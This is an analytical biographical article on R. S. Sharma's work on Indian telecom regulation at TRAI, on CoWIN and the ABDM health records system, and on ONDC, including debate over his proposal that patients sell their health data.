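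Suppose that a new company's customers make 100 million minutes of calls to other networks in a month and receive 60 million. The company pays for the difference of 40 million minutes:

At 14 paise: 40 million × Rs 0.14 = Rs 5.6 million

At 6 paise: 40 million × Rs 0.06 = Rs 2.4 million

The cut saves the company Rs 3.2 million a month, and the other companies together lose the same amount. If traffic were equal in both directions, the rate would not affect the balance.

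Jio offered free calls, so its customers made many more calls than they received. BloombergQuint's *Court Denies Interim Relief To Airtel, Idea On Interconnect Charges* described Jio as a net payer of interconnect charges and Bharti Airtel, with its large rural network, as a net earner. Jio wanted TRAI to abolish the charge, while the older companies wanted it increased.

The charge depended heavily on how TRAI measured the cost of a call. TRAI took the annual cost of running a whole network, subtracted what the network would cost without calls from other companies, and divided the difference by the minutes of those calls. This method counts only what a company would save by not completing its rivals' calls, so it leaves out spectrum and head offices, which the company has to pay for anyway. Several older companies wanted a method that counted a share of all costs, which would have produced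 a higher charge. TRAI answered that this would reward inefficient companies and those that inflated their accounts. It added that many of the same companies had favoured a version of its own method in 2008–09. Most European regulators used the method TRAI chose.

In BloombergQuint's *Interconnect Charges Can't Be A Profit Vertical For Operators, Says TRAI Chairman* (2017), Sharma said that completing a call cost 6 paise and that the interconnect charge could not be a "profit vertical". The figure is right for the additional cost of a call, but it doesn't show that a company could cover its other costs at that price. TRAI answered that companies could recover the rest from their own customers, which would have been difficult while Jio was offering free calls.

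TRAI also pointed to an earlier cut in the charge, from 20 paise to 14 in March 2015. Over the next two years, the average price customers paid per minute fell from 50 paise to 31. But that fall was about three times the size of the cut, and Jio's free calls began during the same period, so the fall is weak evidence of the charge's effect.

The plan for a zero charge assumed that most calls would soon travel as internet data, at almost no cost. Sharma estimated in BloombergQuint's *Why India's Telecom Regulator Wants To Phase Out Call Connect Charges* that only 15 to 16% of the country's network had switched by autumn 2017. The switch took longer than the plan assumed. TRAI reopened the question in September 2019 and then postponed the zero charge to January 2021, by which time Sharma had retired.

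### Did TRAI favour Jio?

In *For whom a lower MTC?*, Sharma's predecessor as chairman, Khullar (2017), cited reports that the cut to 6 paise was worth Rs 5,000 crore (50 billion rupees) to Jio. Chatterjee reported in *Idea moves Bombay HC against IUC order* that Idea Cellular had told the Bombay High Court that only Jio would benefit. Block (2019), in the *Caravan* article *Data Plans*, alleged more broadly that government decisions were helping Jio to monopolise the sector.

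The timing also raised suspicion. TRAI published its consultation paper on 5 August 2016, a month before Jio launched, but the industry already knew that Jio was coming. The Wire's *Jousting with Jio* said that the review had started a year early, but misdated its start to September, when Jio launched.

An earlier dispute had also ended in Jio's favour. In Jio's first weeks, many calls from its network to others failed. Jio said the older companies had not provided enough connection points, while they blamed heavy traffic from its free calls. TRAI sided with Jio and recommended penalties of Rs 1,050 crore each for Airtel and Vodafone and Rs 950 crore for Idea. The Delhi High Court later rejected a challenge by Vodafone Idea, the merged company, according to Developing Telecoms' *Vi penalty plea thrown out by Delhi High Court*. In a 2016 interview with Rathee, *Efforts to browbeat the regulator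 not a great idea*, Sharma said TRAI had to protect customers who were getting poor service.

TRAI defended the interconnect cut by arguing that a charge above cost gives the biggest networks "free money", which they can spend on cheap calls between their own customers. A small network cannot match this, because most of its customers' calls go to other networks. TRAI had also been lowering the charge long before Jio existed, from 30 paise in 2004 to 20 in 2009. The postponement in 2019 hurt Jio, which had begun charging its customers for calls to other networks, and is hard to explain if TRAI was set on helping the company.

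Two high courts declined to stop the cut, without ruling that 6 paise was the right price. The Delhi High Court twice rejected Vodafone's complaint about the consultation, according to Business Standard's *HC upholds order dismissing Vodafone's plea on IUC*, and the Bombay High Court refused to suspend the new rate while it heard Airtel and Idea.

TRAI's February 2018 order on predatory pricing is better evidence for the critics. Under the order, only a company with at least 30% of a regional market could be guilty of predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors. BloombergQuint's *Telecom Tribunal Sets Aside TRAI's February Order On Predatory Pricing* noted that the rule therefore restricted large older companies but not Jio. Such a threshold has a basis in economics, since a small company usually can't drive out its rivals and then raise prices. But Jio belonged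 to India's largest private company and could afford to lose money for years.

The tribunal set aside these provisions on 13 December 2018, as the telecom minister confirmed in Rajya Sabha's *Processing of mobile number portability* (2019). According to Gadgets 360's *TDSAT Sets Aside TRAI Order on Predatory Pricing*, the tribunal called the exemption below 30% an "extreme step and unnecessary abdication" of TRAI's powers. It said limited promotional offers could help a new company instead. The tribunal gave TRAI six months to reconsider, and TRAI appealed to the Supreme Court.

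None of this shows that Sharma or TRAI acted from an improper motive. There was a sound economic argument for the interconnect cut, and it helped Jio because of how Jio's customers used their phones. The pricing order exempted the one company whose prices had caused the complaints, and TRAI could have avoided that.

Jio's market share passed 30% in 15 of the 22 telecom regions within four to five years, according to *A Structural analysis of the Mobile Telecommunications Market*. In *Drop in revenue is a temporary phase*, Singh (2017) asked Sharma about the danger of an oligopoly, and Sharma answered that competition was good for any sector. In 2026 he told ThePrint that Airtel and Jio were "effectively a duopoly" and would keep raising prices.

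### Data ownership, spam and television

In July 2018 TRAI recommended that users own their personal data and that companies holding it be only custodians. It wanted the principle to cover phones, operating systems, browsers and apps as well as networks, which was far beyond its own powers. Parliament passed a general data protection law in 2023 that lets people see, correct and erase data about themselves but does not give them ownership of it. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies up to 18 months to comply with most of them.

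TRAI issued a binding regulation against spam the same month. A bank that wants to text its customers must register its name and the wording of its messages on a distributed ledger, a shared record of which each phone company keeps a copy. Before delivering a text, the phone company checks it against the ledger and the customer's own preferences. In March 2021 the companies began blocking texts that did not match, but they also held up one-time passcodes from banks, and TRAI suspended the checks for a week. The ledger is still in use, but it does little to stop callers who use ordinary mobile numbers and never register. TRAI tightened the rules against them in 2025.

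TRAI also had an app for reporting spam, which needed access to the user's call and message logs. Apple refused to allow this on iPhones, citing privacy. In the 2018 regulation, TRAI threatened to have phones cut off from Indian networks if they did not support the app within six months. Apple added a feature that lets users report individual calls and texts without giving the app access to their full logs, and TRAI's app reached the iPhone that November.

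In March 2017 TRAI issued television rules that made broadcasters publish a price for each pay channel, so that viewers could choose channels instead of buying a large bundle. Lawsuits delayed the rules until early 2019. Viewers then paid a basic fee of up to Rs 130 before tax for 100 channels, plus the price of any pay channels. In 2020 TRAI lowered the price limit for a channel sold in a bundle from Rs 19 to Rs 12. Broadcasters challenged this in the Bombay High Court, then appealed its June 2021 judgment to the Supreme Court in *Indian Broadcasting & Digital Foundation v. Telecom Regulatory Authority of India* (2022). TRAI removed much of the price control by restoring the Rs 19 limit in 2022 and dropping the cap on the basic fee in 2024, but viewers can still buy single channels.

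### Public Wi-Fi

The public Wi-Fi plan was the TRAI project closest to Sharma's work at UIDAI, and he brought in Pramod Varma, Aadhaar's chief architect, to design it. A shopkeeper would buy an internet connection and sell small amounts of data for a few rupees, as shops had once sold phone calls. A customer would register once and could then connect at any participating shop, whichever company ran the hotspot.

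TRAI recommended the scheme in 2017. Sharma says phone companies used their influence in the telecom department to hold it up for nearly three years, until Modi intervened. The cabinet approved it in 2020 as PM-WANI. The government had wanted 10 million hotspots by 2022. By April 2026 India had about 410,000, some of which may not work. When ThePrint visited a Delhi market where the official map showed hundreds of hotspots, shopkeepers knew little or nothing about them.

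Cheap mobile data had removed most of the demand. The shops also had to buy their connections from companies that sold mobile data themselves. Prasanto K. Roy, a technology policy analyst, told ThePrint that these companies often charged commercial rates almost 100 times what the plan had assumed, too much to recover from sales of Rs 5 or Rs 10. The scheme has done better where an institution needs the connection anyway. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, a charity, once ran it at more than 350 sites and now runs it at 50 to 70, most of them tea gardens in Assam and North Bengal.

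Sharma still defends the idea because many families cannot afford a Rs 200 monthly plan for each child who studies online. He wants to connect the hotspots to BharatNet, the state-funded fibre network that reaches about 250,000 village councils. This would avoid the phone companies' prices, but villages often have too few customers in one place to support a hotspot. In April 2026 TRAI opened a consultation on whether to change the model, including whether the government should pay for hotspots. It was still studying the responses in July.

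## Vaccination, health records and online commerce, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, less than four months after Sharma left TRAI, the government made him chairman of the group overseeing CoWIN, the platform India used to book, record and certify COVID-19 vaccinations. On 1 February he also succeeded Indu Bhushan, whose term had ended, as chief executive of the National Health Authority (NHA), according to MediaNama's *Former TRAI chief RS Sharma to take over as CEO*. He held that post until January 2023. The NHA runs PM-JAY, a public insurance scheme that pays for hospital treatment for poorer families. Since August 2020 it had also been building a national system for sharing health records, later named the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission (ABDM).

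IIT Kanpur credits Sharma with leading the development of CoWIN. A first version, which grew out of a system for tracking vaccine stocks, already existed. It had so many faults when vaccination began on 16 January that Maharashtra stopped vaccinating for two days. A reworked version opened on 1 March and let members of the public register themselves for the first time. Sharma's group directed this work, but the health ministry, the United Nations Development Programme and contractors also helped build the system.

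### From registration to certificate

To register online, a person entered a mobile number and the one-time code that CoWIN sent to it, then a name, gender, year of birth and the number of an identity document. Aadhaar was one of nine accepted documents. The person then searched for a centre by postcode or district and booked an available slot. Up to four people could register with one phone number.

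At the vaccination centre, a health worker checked the document and recorded the dose. From May 2021, the worker also had to enter a four-digit code from the booking. The government added this step because some people who had missed their appointments had received messages saying they were vaccinated.

According to TechNet-21, a site for immunisation professionals, CoWIN then sent a reminder for the second dose and produced a certificate, and health workers could use the system to report side effects. The certificate carried a digitally signed QR code, so an airline could check that nobody had forged or altered it. Sharma said in a lecture described by IIT Kanpur (2023) that more than a hundred other apps connected to CoWIN.

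BW Businessworld reported that India had given more than 1.97 billion doses by 28 June 2022. The total later passed 2.2 billion. CoWIN could handle a campaign of that size, but it is less clear how many of the doses depended on it, because India had run large vaccination campaigns on paper before.

### People who could not book online

Health workers, older people and others in the first priority groups could register at a vaccination centre without booking. When the government opened vaccination to people aged 18 to 44 on 1 May 2021, it required them to register and book through CoWIN. Vaccine was scarce, and slots often filled within minutes. Programmers used CoWIN's open interfaces to build alerts for free slots, which helped people who were already online.

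Only about half of Indians, and 38% of women, owned a smartphone, according to Fortune (2021). The magazine quoted a researcher's figure of 846 women with a first dose for every 1,000 men. India has about 940 women per 1,000 men, so women were about 10% less likely than men to have had a dose. Online booking was probably one cause, but pregnant women were also ineligible until July.

The Supreme Court had taken up the government's handling of the pandemic on its own initiative. In May, the government told the court that a family could share one phone number, that villagers could register at their local service centre, and that walk-ins would cause crowding while vaccines were scarce. The judges replied that about 13,000 village councils had no such centre, according to The Business Standard's *Digital divide will have serious implications on right to equality & health*. At a hearing on 31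 May, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud told the government's lawyer that officials were "not aware of the ground realities", Down To Earth's *COVID-19 vaccine update* reported.

The Supreme Court of India (2021) reasoned that, while vaccines were scarce, digital-only booking would send the first doses, free or paid, to better-off people, who might take free slots in distant villages even if they could afford a private hospital. The judges also took the preliminary view that it was "arbitrary and irrational" to make many younger adults pay when older people got free doses. They ordered the government to review its policy.

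By then the government had begun to relax the online booking requirement. A week earlier, it had let each state decide whether to allow on-site registration for younger adults at public centres. At the hearing, the government's lawyer told the judges that people could now walk in if doses were available, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Hearing On Suo Motu COVID Case* (2021). In late June the government confirmed that nobody had to book online.

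It also gave the court figures to show that the digital divide was no obstacle. Udayavani's *Digital divide no more constraint as walk-in, free vaccination allowed* reported that 191 million of the 322 million people on CoWIN, or 59%, had registered on site by 23 June. But that total counts registrations since January and includes all the older people who never had to book, so it is weak evidence about younger adults without phones in May, the people the judges had asked about.

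The second figure, reported by Bar and Bench, was that rural centres had given 56% of the doses between 1 May and 23 June. About two thirds of Indians live in rural areas, so this figure suggests that rural residents received less than their share, especially as some of those doses went to visitors from the cities. The walk-in rule fixed the most obvious fault in the policy, but only after the weeks when doses were hardest to get.

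### The 2023 data exposure

In June 2023, five months after Sharma left NHA, journalists found a Telegram bot that gave out people's CoWIN details. Anyone could type in a phone number and receive the name, date of birth, identity document number and vaccination centre of each person registered under that number.

The health ministry called reports of a breach baseless and said that CoWIN released a person's data only after a one-time code. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior IT minister, said that the bot seemed to use previously stolen data and that nobody appeared to have broken into CoWIN directly. Delhi police later arrested a man from Bihar whose mother was a health worker, so the bot may have relied on a staff login rather than a break-in, though it exposed people's passport or Aadhaar numbers either way.

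### PM-JAY's records

PM-JAY covers up to Rs 500,000 of hospital treatment per family each year. In August 2023, India's Comptroller and Auditor General published an audit of the scheme covering September 2018 to March 2021. Sharma was in charge for only the last two months of that period.

The auditor found almost 750,000 beneficiaries registered under one mobile number, 9999999999. It also found that the scheme had paid about Rs 70 million for treating 3,446 patients whom its database listed as having died during earlier treatment. Some hospitals may have made false claims, or staff may have entered deaths and dates wrongly.

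The government said that it did not use phone numbers to decide who was eligible, so the 750,000 people were not necessarily all fake. But a patient with a made-up number cannot receive a message when a hospital bills the scheme in their name. In August 2022, when Sharma was still chief executive, NHA told the auditor that new software would limit how many families could share a number.

### How ABDM shares records

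The prime minister launched ABDM nationally in September 2021. It gives patients a health account number, called ABHA, and has registries of doctors and of hospitals, clinics and laboratories. Patients can see their records in its apps, and a consent manager handles requests to share them.

Under ABDM, health records stay with the providers that create them rather than in one central place. If a patient has a blood test, the laboratory keeps the result on its own system and links it to the patient's ABHA. When a doctor elsewhere asks to see it, the patient gets a notification listing the records requested and how long the doctor may use them. If the patient agrees, the laboratory sends the result to the doctor.

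A person may have several ABHA identities. The Centre for Policy Research (2022) quoted ABDM's example of a patient who keeps records about their sexual history under a separate identity. Separate identities give patients more privacy, but a doctor who sees only one set of records may miss something important.

Many people got a health ID through CoWIN when they used Aadhaar to register for a vaccination. In *Health ID*, an October 2021 reply to a critical Business Standard editorial, Sharma denied that the IDs were issued by default. He wrote that CoWIN's terms of use explained the purpose and that staff obtained explicit consent at the vaccination centre. According to him, people could also use another document or opt out later, and nobody could link records to an ID without the holder's permission. He added that a hacker who got into one server could not take everyone's records, because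 they were not stored centrally.

Kommuru and Agarwal write in *From Infrastructure to Impact* (2026) that CoWIN supplied about 130 million of the first accounts "without explicit separate consent". Sharma's own description largely supports this, since he says the explanation was in the terms of use for booking a vaccine, which few people read. CoWIN also had no privacy policy for its first six months. These accounts made ABDM look more popular than it was, though an unused ID does little harm by itself.

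His argument about storage is stronger, though it depends on how well each hospital protects its own servers. In November 2022, ransomware disabled the systems of the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in Delhi for about two weeks. According to an article from CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, a medical history is permanent. A patient therefore cannot change a leaked diagnosis the way they could change a stolen password.

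### Many accounts, few shared records

By May 2026 ABDM had more than 880 million ABHA accounts, 500,000 health facilities and 860,000 health professionals. Kommuru and Agarwal, who interviewed 15 people working in the field and studied the government's figures, found much less activity after registration. There are far fewer than 880 million active patients, partly because many accounts are duplicates. In Rajasthan, where front desks create accounts automatically, fewer than 20% of accounts are linked to an electronic record.

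The main purpose of ABDM is to let doctors see records from other hospitals. Kommuru and Agarwal call this use "extremely low" but give no national figure. Patients often do not know that a request is waiting in their app. A doctor in a crowded public hospital has two to five minutes per patient, and where tests are free, it is quicker to order a new test than to request existing records.

Hospitals also have little reason to take part. A mid-sized one may have to spend Rs 3 million to 5 million to connect its software, and NHA has no power to compel it. ABDM's incentives included Rs 20 for each new account, whether or not anyone used it. UIDAI had paid its enrolment agencies in a similar way, but an Aadhaar number is useful as soon as a bank or ration shop accepts it, while a health account is of little use until hospitals put records in it.

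Some parts have worked better. In Uttar Pradesh, patients have used a QR code to register at hospitals more than 22 million times. This has shortened the wait at the front desk, although some of the queue has moved to the specialists. Sharma also told BW Businessworld in 2022 that NHA was planning an insurance claims exchange and wanted to adapt CoWIN for other vaccines. The exchange now exists, and the government has since introduced U-WIN, a similar platform for routine vaccination.

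Kommuru and Agarwal want regulators to make insurers use the exchange for larger claims, so that hospitals have to keep digital records to be paid. Critics had worried about this link with insurance from the start. The India Forum's *A Deep Dive for Big Money* (2022) argued that insurers could use health records to raise premiums or refuse claims, and that a voluntary ID could become compulsory in practice, as Aadhaar had. Tying payment to ABDM would probably get more records into the system, but it would also make both outcomes more likely.

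### ONDC

The Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) is a government-backed attempt to do for online shopping what UPI did for payments. A shopper can search in one company's app and find a grocer listed through another's, whereas on Amazon both would have to use the same platform. A third company may deliver the order. This works because the apps exchange searches, orders and payments in the same format.

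The commerce ministry set up ONDC in 2021, and Sharma and Nilekani joined its advisory council that year. Sharma became ONDC's non-executive chairman on 12 September 2024 and resigned in December, citing personal reasons. He kept his seat on the council, according to Inc42's *R S Sharma Steps Down As Non-Executive Chairperson Of ONDC*.

At the time, ONDC claimed more than 600,000 sellers and 12 million orders a month, including taxi rides. It was also paying participating companies incentives, which they used for discounts, and had just cut these from Rs 6 million to Rs 4 million for the month. These order figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people would use ONDC without the discounts. Sharma had little time to affect any of this in his three months as non-executive chairman.

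### Should patients sell their data?

Since leaving NHA, Sharma has argued that patients should be able to earn money from their health data. He discussed the idea in an interview with The Core, *How Blockchain Can Unify India's Health Data And Improve Research*, where he also called for wider private use of Aadhaar. The interviewer mentioned his recent Indian Express article, which he seems to have written with at least one other person, since he described what "we" had argued in it.

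The article they were discussing was almost certainly *Critical gaps in Health Information* (2025), which the newspaper published on 9 April. It starts from the same problem that Kommuru and Agarwal found. During a consultation, neither the doctor nor the patient cares what the record might be worth later, so small private clinics have no reason to keep digital records. The article proposes treating data as property that patients can keep or sell. Patients would then choose clinics that kept good records, and clinics would go digital to attract them. TRAI had recommended in 2018, under Sharma, that people own their data, but it had not proposed a market.

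The paper blames a "nebulous sense of privacy" borrowed from the West for standing in the way. It says American hospitals earn billions of dollars from anonymised records while the patients get nothing. It also wrongly says American law bars patients from passing their records to a third party. Patients there can have a provider send their electronic records to anyone they choose.

The plan depends on the price of a record, which the authors do not estimate. A hospital with 10,000 patients that spent Rs 3 million to 5 million on connecting to ABDM would need to recover Rs 300 to 500 per patient before the patients earned anything. A small clinic would spend less but would also have fewer records to sell.

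Among other benefits, the authors expect that AI researchers could use large sets of Indian records to train models that diagnose patients and support doctors' decisions. Sharma has said little else in public about AI. The records on sale might not represent the country well. Doctors are supposed to upload patient data to ABDM themselves, but the average doctor sees 40 to 60 patients a day and has little time to do so, according to The Wire. Buyers would probably start with the large private hospitals, whose records are already digital, and a model trained on their patients may work less well for people in villages.

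In *Data and privacy*, Khera (2026) opposes any market in personal data. She submitted her commentary nine days after the Indian Express article appeared but mentions neither the article nor Sharma. She does answer the general argument, which Nilekani and others had already made, that property rights would give people control of their data.

Khera mainly objects that selling personal data means selling privacy, which India's Supreme Court has recognised as a fundamental right. She uses four tests from the philosopher Debra Satz for markets a society should restrict or ban: whether people sell out of desperation, whether they understand the deal, whether it can seriously harm them, and whether it can seriously harm society. Khera thinks personal data fails all four. A student short of money may hand over a list of contacts for a Rs 100 coupon without knowing who will use the list next, and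 the friends on it have not agreed to anything. Health data raises the same problem of consent, since one person's genetic test can reveal a relative's risk of disease.

Most of Khera's examples come from shopping, lending and social media, so they are weaker evidence against a supervised market that sells only to medical researchers. Her point about anonymity applies to that market too. The Indian Express article says that "extremely effective" tools can remove identifying details, but Khera replies that buyers can often work out whose data it is. In the 1990s the American computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous hospital records by matching birth dates, sex and postcodes with the voter roll. A lifelong medical record contains many more details to match. Researchers can reduce the risk by working with the records on a secure computer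 and taking away only totals, but then the patient is not selling the data in the sense that Sharma's proposal requires.

Sharma also wants to use blockchain for medical records. A blockchain is a distributed ledger, like the one in TRAI's spam rules, designed so that nobody can alter old entries without being noticed. The records would stay with the hospitals, and the blockchain would hold only a hash of each one, the same kind of digital fingerprint that eSign uses. A patient could give a doctor or researcher a digital token that opens the record, and Aadhaar would be used to prove that the right person had consented.

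A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since the hospital filed it, but not that the diagnosis was right. It does not make a record anonymous, although Sharma described anonymity as one of blockchain's advantages. ABDM already has a system for consent, and CoWIN's certificates were already hard to forge without a blockchain. The proposal does little about the reasons doctors and patients do not use ABDM now. *Could Being (a) Patient Actually Reward You?* (Ved, 2025), part of a series produced in partnership with the blockchain company Algorand, presented Sharma's idea more favourably.

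Sharma suggested the same method for land records and for tracing medicines. He had chaired a meeting on counterfeit drugs, and proposed that customers scan a code on the packet to check that it came from the factory. The case for a shared record is stronger for tracing, because manufacturers, wholesalers and shops all need to add to it and may not trust one another. A counterfeiter could still copy a genuine code, so the system would also have to detect when the same code appeared in several places.

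### Professorship and honours

By October 2023, Sharma was a distinguished visiting professor at IIT Kanpur. He advises the institute's digital health projects. In a lecture there that month on digital public infrastructure, he divided it into technical standards, government rules, and a market in which companies compete to build services on top.

IIT Kanpur chose him for its Distinguished Alumnus Award in 2016. He could not attend that year, so the institute's director, Abhay Karandikar, presented it to him during a later visit, according to Communications Today's *TRAI Chief Conferred With IIT-K's Alumnus Award*. The trade magazine Voice & Data named him Telecom Person of the Year in 2019 and gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2022. The Economic Times also gave him a lifetime award for telecom in 2022.
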